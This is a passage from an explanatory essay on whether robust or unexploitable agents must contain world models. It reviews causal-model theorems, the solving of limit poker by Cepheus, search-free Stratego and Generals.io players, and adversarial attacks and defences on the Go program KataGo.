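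The theorem requires the agent to do well at every goal up to a given depth. In an experiment, though, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate world model even from an agent that failed some goals completely. The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals. An agent that learned just those would, in principle, have enough information to work out how to achieve any other goal in the same environment.

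Goals that concern only the next state are not enough to force a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all of them even when no limit on the probability of any particular outcome can be inferred from its policy. To light a lamp at the next step, an agent only needs to press whichever of two buttons is more likely to work. That button is the right choice whether the two work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

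The agent in the X–Y example also makes only one decision, but it has to know the probabilities because each mixture of interventions tests whether the probability of Y is above or below a different threshold. The lamp agent always has the same two buttons with the same odds. The variety that forces a model can come from changes in the environment or from long-term goals, and a system with one short-term goal in an unchanging environment has neither source of variety.

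Richens and colleagues add that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in a single environment. If X and Y are both features of the current state, an agent can plan for any goal in a single environment by knowing how one whole state leads to the next, without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X. It needs to know the direction of causation if it has to cope when someone forces X to a new value.

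### Actions with consequences, random choices and hidden states

Richens and Everitt exclude decisions that affect the environment, which leaves out almost every game and robot. Yamin and colleagues report that *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan, 2025) removed this restriction. It covers sequences of decisions whose effects on the environment influence the score.

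Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random. This is a serious restriction for adversarial play, because the only unexploitable strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random. Randomness might also let an agent perform adequately without learning. If the robot chose between its gripper's two options by tossing a coin, it would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, whatever the gripper's true odds.

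Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent must know the odds to do better than this coin toss on every goal. If its failure rate is below one half, its choices again reveal the probabilities, though less precisely than if it never randomized. With a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.189 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 without randomization.

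Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that reveal the probabilities of an agent that never randomizes. Each goal offers a choice between getting an outcome several times in a row and missing it several times in a row. An outcome with probability 0.3 is less likely to happen on one try than to fail on three in a row (34%), but more likely to happen on one try than to fail on four in a row (24%). An optimal agent's choices on these two goals therefore show that the probability lies between 0.28 and 0.32.

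Cifuentes's theorem holds even for an agent that cannot see the full state, including one to which every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the block and try the gripper as many times as the goal requires. Its only real decision is the opening bet, which requires knowing how often the gripper works.

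Such an agent could achieve its goal without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. The result therefore holds for hidden states only with an unusual kind of goal, since most practical tasks have a time limit or some visible sign of success.

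### Average performance and partial models

Nayebi requires low regret only on average and also allows random choices. Part of the resulting limit on the average error shrinks as the goals get longer, but the rest is proportional to the average regret and does not shrink. With an average normalized regret of 0.1, the limit never falls below 0.1, however long the goals are. A model with an average error of 0.1 could be exactly right about nine transitions in ten and completely wrong about the tenth, which an adversary could seek out.

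Nayebi also proves that an agent's memory must store differently any two histories that call for confident but opposite predictions. Suppose two patients have the same symptoms today, but only one took a drug last week. That patient has a 90% chance of recovering by tomorrow, and the other has a 10% chance. An agent that stores both histories the same way has to make the same bet on both patients, or randomize with the same odds. Its average normalized regret on the two bets is 0.44 whatever it does.

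An agent should bet on recovery whether the chance is 60% or 90%, so these bets do not reveal the probabilities. Nayebi recovers them by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, as the odds vary. The odds at which the agent switches give the probability, as in the X–Y example. Even perfect choices leave some causal questions open, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

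Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version for agents that are competent at only some actions in some situations. A robot arm, for example, can pick up a block beside its gripper but not one across the room. They define an affordance as a combination of situation and action that achieves its intended result. If an agent usually does well at long tasks built from its affordances, it must have an accurate model of what those actions do in those situations. The theorem does not require it to model anything else.

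Partial models can also make planning easier. Khetarpal and colleagues had a language model predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. When the language model first narrowed the search to workable moves, the search found a rewarding arrangement of three blocks after an average of 2.75 simulated runs. A search over all moves found none within its limit of four runs. The experiment tests how useful partial models are, but it doesn't test the theorem, which is about what a competent agent must already know.

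### Why the goal stays open

None of these theorems derives a goal. Richens and Everitt assume the utility function is known, and in the work on many goals, the agent receives each goal from outside. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from an environment and a policy. Their own procedure derives the environment from a policy and a goal.

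In the X–Y example, a questioner who is wrong about the agent's goal can infer the wrong probability. Suppose a correct guess of 0 earns two points and a correct guess of 1 earns one. With X forced to 1, the agent's guess flips when the chance that Y is 1 falls to two-thirds, at q = 0.259. A questioner who believed that both guesses earned one point would calculate a probability of 0.675 instead of 0.9.

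The questioner could discover the mistake by directly setting Y to 1 with a known probability. The guess would flip at a probability of two-thirds instead of one half, which would reveal the unequal points. So an observer can sometimes learn a robust agent's goal from its behaviour. But an agent could be equally robust under either scoring rule, so robustness does not favour one goal over the other.

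Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their theorem, that anyone with an accurate causal network can work out a low-regret policy for any utility function that depends on the network's variables. An agent that is robust in pursuit of one goal therefore has the information it would need to pursue many others. A developer who knows only that a system is robust cannot conclude that it has the intended goal, or that it has a harmful one.

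An agent's goal influences which parts of the world its model has to cover. An agent that earns points for guessing Y needs to know about X, which affects Y. It can ignore a variable that Y affects if it never sees that variable and its score does not depend on it. Gaps in a model may therefore hint at the goal it served, but many goals depend on the same variables.

Nayebi's work comes closest to finding something like a motive. If the same test calls for opposite bets under different hidden conditions, the agent's memory must track those conditions. Nayebi compares the variables that do this to the emotional and bodily states that influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks. But these variables record which conditions hold, and the test still determines what counts as success.

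An agent can be competent at many goals even if those goals are inconsistent with one another. The dean in the money-pump example could instruct an agent to obtain contract C, then B, then A, at $20 a swap. An agent that carried out each instruction perfectly would have no regret on any of them, but would end up with the original contract and $60 less.

The theorems apply only to systems that do well by some standard, but that standard can belong to whoever runs the test. A program that outputs the right guesses about Y satisfies the assumptions of Richens and Everitt whether or not it represents the score anywhere. This answers an objection that someone who believes robustness requires an agent could raise, that the theorems assume goal-directed behaviour from the start.

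Two players can also share a model and have opposite goals. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose each of them plays against a machine that shows heads 70% of the time. Both need to know that figure and can win 70% of their rounds, the matcher by always showing heads and the mismatcher by always showing tails. When they play each other, the maximin strategy for both is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Their policies are then identical and have zero exploitability, although their goals are opposite.

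## The case that unexploitable play is only skill

The theorems about world models assume that a system does nearly as well as possible in every environment it meets. A player with zero exploitability only has to avoid falling below the value of the game, which is a weaker standard. People who think unexploitable play is only skill base their argument on this difference. Some strategies that no opponent can beat use no information about the opponent, no planning during play and no representation of a goal.

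### Playing with a die

A player can follow the maximin strategy in rock-paper-scissors by secretly rolling a die and playing rock on a 1 or 2, paper on a 3 or 4, and scissors on a 5 or 6. The player's exploitability is zero, even though the player's moves don't depend on the opponent at all.

Suppose the opponent plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. Always playing paper would win 60% of rounds and lose 20%, averaging 0.4 a round. The dice player still averages zero, so its regret is 0.4 a round.

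Suppose there is also a second opponent who favours paper in the same way, and a third who favours scissors. Any single move has regrets of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 against the three opponents, in some order. A policy that treats all three alike therefore has an average regret of 0.4, whatever mix of moves it uses. To do better, a player must play differently against at least two of them, which requires some information about which one it is facing.

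The same gap between the two standards exists in every two-player zero-sum game. A strategy with zero exploitability earns at least the value of the game against anyone, so its regret against a particular opponent is at most

(what a best response earns against that opponent) − (the value of the game).

This quantity is the opponent's own exploitability, which is zero for a perfect opponent and can be very large for a weak one. A player with zero exploitability is guaranteed a minimum result, but it must adapt to its opponents to achieve low regret against a varied set of them. The world-model theorems rely on this adaptation, so a guaranteed minimum alone does not satisfy their assumptions.

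Adapting can also make a player easier to beat. Someone who always plays paper to punish the first opponent has an exploitability of 1, because the opponent, whose fondness for rock may be a trap, can switch to scissors and win every round. A more cautious player might choose paper in a tenth of the rounds and roll the die in the rest. That earns 0.04 a round against the first opponent but loses 0.1 a round to anyone who always plays scissors. Unless the player can be sure that the opponent won't change, selection for low exploitability works against using what the player has learned about the opponent.

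Richens and Everitt describe agents as systems that would act differently if they knew the consequences of their actions had changed, as a firm changes its prices when demand shifts. The dice player would play the same way even if it were told about the opponent's habits, so by this test it is not an agent.

Rock-paper-scissors is unusual in that random play is unexploitable, because its three moves are symmetrical. In a simplified form of no-limit poker, random play is more exploitable than always folding. Timbers and colleagues report that best responses, added over both seats, win 8.80 big blinds a game from a player that acts at random, but only 1.50 from one that always folds. A big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as the game's unit of stakes. An unexploitable poker player needs a great deal of information about when to bet, call and fold. It is less clear that it also needs a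 planner or a goal.

### How a computer solved a form of poker

In heads-up limit hold'em, two players receive two private cards each and bet as five shared cards appear, with fixed limits on the size and number of bets. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, each defined by the cards a player can see and the bets so far. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced a strategy so close to unexploitable that they called the game essentially solved. Their program Cepheus plays this strategy. An extended version of the paper with the same title (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) added results from matches against other programs and people.

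The method is a variant of counterfactual regret minimization, in which two copies of a player improve against each other. "Regret" here is a running total kept in hindsight: how much better the player would have done so far by always taking a certain action. The basic version works as follows:

1. *Start with any strategy.* Both copies might begin by choosing among the legal actions at random.
2. *Value every action.* At each decision point, the algorithm calculates what each action would earn against the other copy's current strategy. It weights the result by how often the cards and the other copy's play would lead to that point if the player did everything it could to reach it. This "if" is the counterfactual in the name.
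3. *Update the regrets.* The algorithm subtracts what the current strategy earns at that point from what each action would earn, and adds the difference to that action's total.
4. *Change the strategy.* On the next pass, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

Rock-paper-scissors has only one decision point. If one copy plays the even mix and the other plays 60% rock, the first copy's regrets are 0 for rock, 0.4 for paper and −0.4 for scissors. Only paper has a positive total, so the first copy switches to paper, which makes scissors the other copy's most profitable move. The two strategies can keep cycling this way, but their averages over all the passes approach the even mix. In a zero-sum game, if neither copy could have done much better in hindsight with a single fixed strategy, neither average strategy is very exploitable.

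Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant called CFR+, which never lets a regret total fall below zero. In the older method, an action with a total of −100 must make up all 100 points before the player tries it again. In CFR+ its total is zero, so the player can try it as soon as it proves useful. They also found that they could use the players' latest strategies without averaging over the passes.

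The computation ran on 200 machines for 68.5 days and made 1,579 passes through the whole game. Merging hands that are identical except for swapped suits reduced the decision points to 1.38 × 10^13. The numbers would still have filled 262 terabytes uncompressed, but compression reduced this to 10.9 terabytes.

The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. Bowling and colleagues imagine an opponent who knows the whole strategy, never makes a mistake and plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those roughly 61 million games, the opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds on average, but because of luck would still have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

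### The finished strategy in play

Cepheus looks up its situation in the stored table and picks an action at random, using the probabilities listed there. When it acts first as the dealer, it calls 0.06% of the time and otherwise raises or folds. Neil Burch, who helped to solve the game, explains in Card Player's *How Supercomputers Will Transform The Way We Learn Poker* that the strategy is fixed and does not adapt to the opponent. Tim Reiff, a former professional who builds poker programs as a hobby, finds it hard to learn from. Anyone can look up how often to bet a given hand, but the table contains no reasons or general rules.

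Any behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility function, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued. So although an observer could describe Cepheus as maximizing its expected winnings, that description does not establish that anything in the program represents winnings.

In poker, a strategy that guarantees a minimum result can win less than one that adapts to its opponent. The University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group's *General Information* explains that the group looks for strategies that lose as little as possible, rather than ones that win the most from a given player. Bowling and colleagues measured the difference by playing Cepheus against older programs whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The table below gives amounts in thousandths of a big blind per game, and regret is the best response's winnings minus those of Cepheus.

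| Opponent | Best response wins | Cepheus wins | Regret of Cepheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 | 213.1 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 | 421.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 | 98.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 | 27.9 |

Cepheus beat all four poker programs, but against Hyperborean 2009 it won only about 4% of what a best response would have won. Hyperborean 2009 was the most exploitable of the four, yet Cepheus won less from it than from Polaris 2008. Cepheus plays a fixed strategy, so it profits only from mistakes that happen to lose chips against that strategy.

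People make many such mistakes. Cepheus won an average of about 170 thousandths of a big blind per game in more than 3.5 million games against visitors to a website. Bowling and colleagues sorted the regular visitors into five groups by skill, using separate games to sort them and to measure Cepheus's winnings. Cepheus won 225 thousandths per game from the weakest group and 87 from the strongest, while a professional typically hopes to win about 50 from a weaker player. According to Card Player, David Sklansky, a professional player and author, told Bloomberg that a professional would beat a beginner by even more than Cepheus would. He may be right, since a professional can adjust to a beginner's particular errors.

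Even on the skill-only view, the table contains some information about the world. Its probabilities partly reflect the odds of the deck, because some hands win more often than others. The calculations behind it also prove that the dealer has an advantage worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game. But this information concerns one deck and one set of rules. If someone removed all the sevens, Cepheus would go on using the old probabilities. Poker opponents can't change the deck, so they never test whether a player could cope with such a change.

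### The process that built the table

Garrabrant's conjecture allows the agent to be in the history that produced a program, and Cepheus's history fits this well. The program that computed Cepheus's strategy contained the rules of poker, so it could predict the results of any action. It ranked those results by chips won and kept revising its choices for every situation in the game. This is close to agent structure, even though the solving program never played a real opponent. The history also includes the people who designed the algorithm and chose the game.

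This reply supports the claim that unexploitable play requires optimization somewhere, but it does not show that the player contains an agent. Suppose the organizers of a match announced that whoever lost the most chips would win. Someone could enter the new payoffs into the solving program and run it again for two months, but Cepheus would keep making the same bets. Wentworth wanted a search process that can accept a new goal while everything else stays the same, and only the solving program has one. The reply also does little to support the claim that adversaries create agents, since in this case the agent-like part came first and produced the unexploitable player.

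### Games too large for a table

Cepheus needs a little under one byte for each decision point that remains after merging equivalent hands. Heads-up no-limit hold'em, where players choose their bet sizes, has around 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues point out that this is more than the number of atoms in the universe, so no improvement in hardware will make a complete table possible. However, in 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer judged it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker, and limit hold'em, a smaller game, was solved within two decades.

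Programmers can shrink a table by treating similar situations as the same. Reiff's program Prelude plays no-limit hold'em from 25.5 billion stored probabilities, and it came second in one category of a computer poker competition in 2014. But merging situations leaves weaknesses. Hyperborean 2011 solved a simplified version of limit hold'em, and a best response in the real game wins 106 thousandths of a big blind from it. CFR-BR used the same simplification but minimized its losses in the real game, and a best response still wins 37 thousandths from it. Timbers and colleagues report that a simple search for good replies can exploit a surprising number of the competition's winners.

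The objection about size therefore holds for complete tables. *Ruling out lookup tables* shows that even compressed tables would be too large, so a player of a very large game has to calculate its replies in some more compact way. This calculation doesn't have to involve planning, because a neural network can turn a position directly into a move through a fixed series of calculations, and it can handle far more positions than it has parameters.

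### Strong players without built-in search

Many game programs use explicit search, which means they try out possible moves and replies before choosing. A few very strong programs do not search, and for some years the best known of these was DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. It plays Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon.

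*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that this record is weaker evidence than it looks. Most strong players had left Gravon by then. The opponents did not know they faced a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

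Sokota and colleagues built a much stronger player, Ataraxos. Its networks start with no knowledge of strategy and learn through self-play, shifting probability towards decisions that lead to wins. In a 20-game series it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt, and had three weeks to study its play and prepare. Ataraxos passed a fairly demanding test of resistance to an adaptive opponent, but 20 games against one person cannot establish how exploitable it is.

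That version of Ataraxos does use search. Before each move, one network proposes likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. The program then plays candidate moves forward for up to 40 turns, using its own move network for both sides, and compares the predicted results. It therefore has agent structure, but it doesn't model the particular person it is playing. Because it uses its own play to predict the opponent's moves, even its planning is meant to produce a strong general strategy rather than adapt to that person.

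The version without search comes from a smaller variant called Barrage Stratego, which gives each side eight pieces. The search component was not ready when the matches began, so the move network played alone, against three of the world's four top-ranked players:

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (ranked fourth) | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (ranked third) | 36 | 12 | 2 |
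| Pim Niemeijer (ranked first) | 26 | 21 | 3 |

The margin over Niemeijer is small enough to be luck, but the margin over Crot is not. With search added, the program beat Niemeijer with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws, even though Niemeijer had already played 50 games against a very similar opponent.

In the full game, search adds about 120 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a lead that size predicts a score of about 67%, but it takes some 300 times as long per move. Most of the skill is already in the network, and search can even weaken play. Sokota and colleagues tried a version of the search that could depart freely from the network's usual choices. It rated about 360 points below the network alone because it relied too heavily on quirks of its own simulated opponent. Together, these results are evidence that planning helps but is not the source of all strong play.

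A newer example comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, see only the areas near their own territory and try to capture each other's hidden general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network against its current self for seven days on four graphics processors. The reward depended only on whether it won or lost. The trained network picked its moves directly, one every half-second, on an ordinary laptop.

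The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It also won all 13 rated games against Human.exe, which has far more planning written into it. On each turn, Human.exe goes through about thirty kinds of plan in a fixed order and uses the first that applies. It also keeps explicit estimates of where hidden armies and the enemy general might be. In this game, at least, a trained network without hand-built planning or beliefs consistently beat a program that had both.

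These results show that programmers can produce superhuman play without building in a search procedure, but not that the players are unexploitable. Straka and colleagues did not measure exploitability, and their program lost about one rated game in six. Even a perfect player would be expected to lose some games with so much hidden information, so the win rate does not show how much a best response would gain. Limit hold'em remains the stronger case for unexploitable play because researchers calculated the worst possible loss.

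The network may still have a model of the game even though it has no built-in search. Straka and colleagues examined its attention heads, the components that control how information moves between parts of the network's input. Most had no clear function, but one seemed to track the opponent's general before it became visible. After first contact with the enemy, this head attended most strongly to the three-by-three block of the grid containing the general on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. On 79% of turns, its strongest attention was within one block of the general's. Straka and colleagues have not tested whether this signal affects the network's moves.

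A network may also have learned to search without anyone programming it to, and neither its match results nor a description of its training can rule this out. The Generals.io network has only seven layers, so it can do only a short chain of calculations for each move, though it can do many in parallel. It could not run a long search that examines one line of play after another, but it might run a shallow one that compares several plans at once.

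## Whether adversarial training delivers the robustness the theorems assume

The world-model theorems apply to a system trained against opponents only if that training produces low regret, which is the first of the four claims in the chain. The Stratego and Generals.io programs beat most of the strong players they meet, but nobody has calculated how much a best response would win against them. Go offers the best evidence on whether such training produces low regret, because researchers have repeatedly attacked and repaired the same very strong program.

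### Why a best response almost always wins

Go involves no chance or hidden information and, with the usual half-point in the scoring, no draws, so in every position one side can force a win. If a player with a fixed strategy ever turns a won position into a lost one, and an opponent can steer the game there, the opponent's best response will win every time.

An opponent can reach such mistakes even when they are very rare. Suppose a player goes wrong at random in one position in a million, and the opponent has ten sensible moves each turn. By the seventh turn, the opponent can choose among ten million lines of play, about ten of which will end in a mistake. A game of Go lasts far longer. To be safe, the player would need a correct reply in every position an opponent could bring about, and no computer can work out all of these replies.

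Some enormous games have a short perfect strategy. For example, if two people take turns placing identical coins on a round table until no more will fit, the first player can win by starting in the exact centre and then always placing a coin directly opposite the other player's last one. Nobody knows of a strategy like this for Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore assumed that KataGo, the strongest public Go program, had weaknesses, and wanted to know how hard they were to find.

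Training removes only the weaknesses that opponents find, because a mistake that no opponent provokes is never penalised. In self-play, the opponent is a copy with the same misjudgements. If a Go network rates a doomed group of stones as safe, neither copy has a reason to attack such a group, so their games may never expose the error. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration in this way.

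Self-play can also fail to converge. The two copies can keep cycling while only their average approaches unexploitable play, as in the basic method for solving poker, but developers of neural networks usually keep the latest network, not an average. One remedy, used in DeepNash, is to pull each new policy towards a saved earlier one, which is replaced at intervals. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) found that if the saved policy gets too old, this pull can make the program exploitable again. This happened in 10 of 40 training runs at a conventional setting, and in none of 40 when policies were pulled towards a running average of past policies instead. The two methods did equally well when Savcı tuned each of them carefully.

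### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Researchers cannot compute an exact best response to a Go program, so they use a learned best response, an opponent trained against a frozen copy of the program. An exact best response would do at least as well, so the learned opponent's results give only a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The true figure can be much higher. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on a poker player that always calls. An exact best response to that player wins 2.33 big blinds a game over both seats, but their learned opponent won only 1.61. A local best response, which looks a few steps ahead and then relies on a rule of thumb, won 2.31. Against a player that acts at random, however, the local method won only 65% of the possible winnings, while the learned opponent won 99%. Attacks can therefore prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attack may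 simply have missed one.

Recent work on other games confirms that results in ordinary matches do not reliably predict exploitability. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart against a learned best response. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

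*PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a similar case in competitive Pokémon. One of the program's search methods performed comparably to a set of fixed opponents but lost to a local best response that had access to its strategy. It lost with every way the program had of turning search results into moves.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo learns through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Timbers and colleagues had already trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, an earlier program of the same type. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

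In 2022, Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's strongest network and trained attackers against it. The attackers could query the network about any position, but could not see its internal settings. The first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing and trained a second attacker, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute:

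| KataGo's search | Rule against early passing | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 95.7% |
| 10 million visits | No | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Most amateurs can beat the attacker, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges whether large groups of stones that form a loop are safe. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo has many chances to save its group but doesn't detect the danger, and it still predicts a win many moves after its position is lost. More search helps only partly, probably because the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

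These results also measure KataGo's regret if we treat the attacker as the environment. A competent amateur could beat this attacker in most games, and an expert could win nearly all of them. KataGo with 4,096 visits won about 4%, so its regret was over 90 percentage points. The same program would have had very little regret against any human playing normally.

Some other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The attacker won some games against other leading programs without further training, and human experts learned its strategy well enough to beat several programs consistently. Different teams built these programs, but most probably learned through similar forms of self-play.

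### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adversarial training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions modelled on the attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent, as Go players found other positions of the same kind. The new networks defended well against the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network using 4,096 visits.

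Tseng and colleagues then studied this defence and two others. They trained new attackers against each one, so the rows below involve several different attackers:

| Defence | Visits | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's training, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
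| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 91% of games needed only 6% of the compute used to train its victim. KataGo is stronger than any human from about 64 visits, so 512 visits are ample for superhuman play. The attacker exploited a new error that did not involve loops, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot take one back because of the rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, but its evaluation of the position did not take proper account of that input.

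This error was less useful when KataGo searched more. The attacker that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits went back to using loops. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that it won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues responded with another attacker, which used a larger loop and beat the May 2024 network in more than half of games.

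The second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, which had not met any of the intermediate versions, beat it in 81% of games after using less than 5% as much compute. With 4,096 visits, KataGo cut this attacker's win rate to 4%. The last attacker in the series, which had trained for longer, still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

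The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the top human players, but a loop attack still beat it in 78% of games. This makes self-play, or deep learning more generally, the likelier cause.

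Nine rounds of attacks did not give KataGo a general understanding of loops. It learned to handle the versions it had seen but still lost to variants that people find hardly any harder. Beginners can defend against all of them after a short explanation. These results bear on Thane's argument that varied attacks should favour general procedures over stored responses.

The attacks did come to require more compute, however, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single fixed attack takes little. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The difficulty is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as the defence during the arms race. Nine rounds may have been too few to produce a general procedure.

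KataGo remains extremely strong in normal play. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat it 2–1 in an official match in 2026, but he started with a two-stone handicap and had more time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he had these advantages because people can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms. Yet in the 2024 study, a human expert beat the defended programs by using the attackers' strategies.

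### Training against a population

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might expose more weaknesses than self-play does. *FightLadder* (2024) introduced a set of fighting games for testing such methods, and Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the results for Street Fighter.

In league training, some agents try to win in general while others specialize in finding their weaknesses. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, keeps a pool of past policies, works out an unexploitable mixture of them, trains a best response to that mixture and adds it to the pool. For each method, Ding took the highest-rated agent, froze it and trained a fresh exploiter against it. Both players controlled the same character, so an agent with zero exploitability would lose no more than half its games. The table gives the exploiter's average win rate over three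 runs, against agents playing on each side of the screen:

| How the agent trained | Against left-side agent | Against right-side agent |
|---|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent only | 99% | 99% |
| Two agents learning side by side | 96% | 91% |
| Against all past versions equally | 100% | 95% |
| PSRO | 97% | 88% |
| League | 94% | 94% |

League training and PSRO made agents slightly harder to exploit, but none of the methods came close to 50%. People could also beat the agents fairly reliably with simple tactics, such as defending and using well-timed low kicks.

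The agents were not very good, though. The game's built-in opponent beat most of them and was rated higher than the best league agent on the right-hand side. Population training might work better in a system that has already mastered its game. But the Street Fighter results show that a large and varied set of opponents is not enough by itself to make agents robust. League training ran for about 640 million steps on each side and included opponents trained only to exploit the league's agents.

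### What an opponent can change

Even if adversarial training produced a Go program that no opponent could beat, the program would not satisfy the assumptions of the causal theorem. Richens and Everitt require low regret under interventions on every variable that matters to the score. In Go, these interventions would include leaving some captured stones on the board, or sometimes moving a stone one point to the left of where the player put it. Opponents can only place a stone or pass, under rules that never change. Because they cannot make these interventions, a program that plays ordinary Go perfectly could be helpless against them.

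The theorem about many goals keeps the rules fixed, but Go does not meet its assumptions either. The theorem assumes an agent that is competent at a wide range of goals, while a Go program's opponents test only whether it can win. The program may well learn to capture groups and surround territory along the way, but training to win does not require it to pursue such aims on request, in whatever order someone specifies, as the theorem's agent can.

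Developers can give adversaries more power than a Go player has. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained self-play agents on small games and then let an adversary remove some of their legal actions. In the largest version of Leduc poker, with 5,531 situations for the agent to learn, the agent lost an average of 0.09 a hand with all its actions. It lost 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when the adversary chose which to remove.

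The adversary's choice of situations mattered more than their number. In standard Leduc poker, Kujur removed actions in the same number of situations either at random or by the adversary's choice. The agent lost 1.03 a hand in the random case and 2.32 in the other. The pattern also appeared in a game without cards, in which the agent has to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid while a predator tries to intercept it:

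| Actions removed | Agent's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| "Up", everywhere | 0.71 |
| Random choice | 0.04 |
| Adversary's choice | −0.58 |

An agent that could never move up found other routes and scored just as well, but an adversary that removed different moves in different places turned a good score into a bad one.

However, these are falls in score, and the theorems are about regret. Removing actions also lowers the best achievable score. If an adversary forced a poker player to fold every hand, the player would lose heavily but have no regret, since no policy could do better. Kujur's agents kept training while their actions were missing, and in a test on a mid-sized version of Leduc poker, further training brought no recovery, so some of the loss may have been unavoidable. Distinguishing unavoidable loss from a failure to adapt would require calculating the best achievable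 score for each set of removed actions.

Still, the experiments show how much self-play results depend on conditions that stay fixed during self-play. Each agent had trained against an opponent that could do anything the rules allowed, but the agent had always been able to use all of its actions.

### Accurate models in exploitable systems

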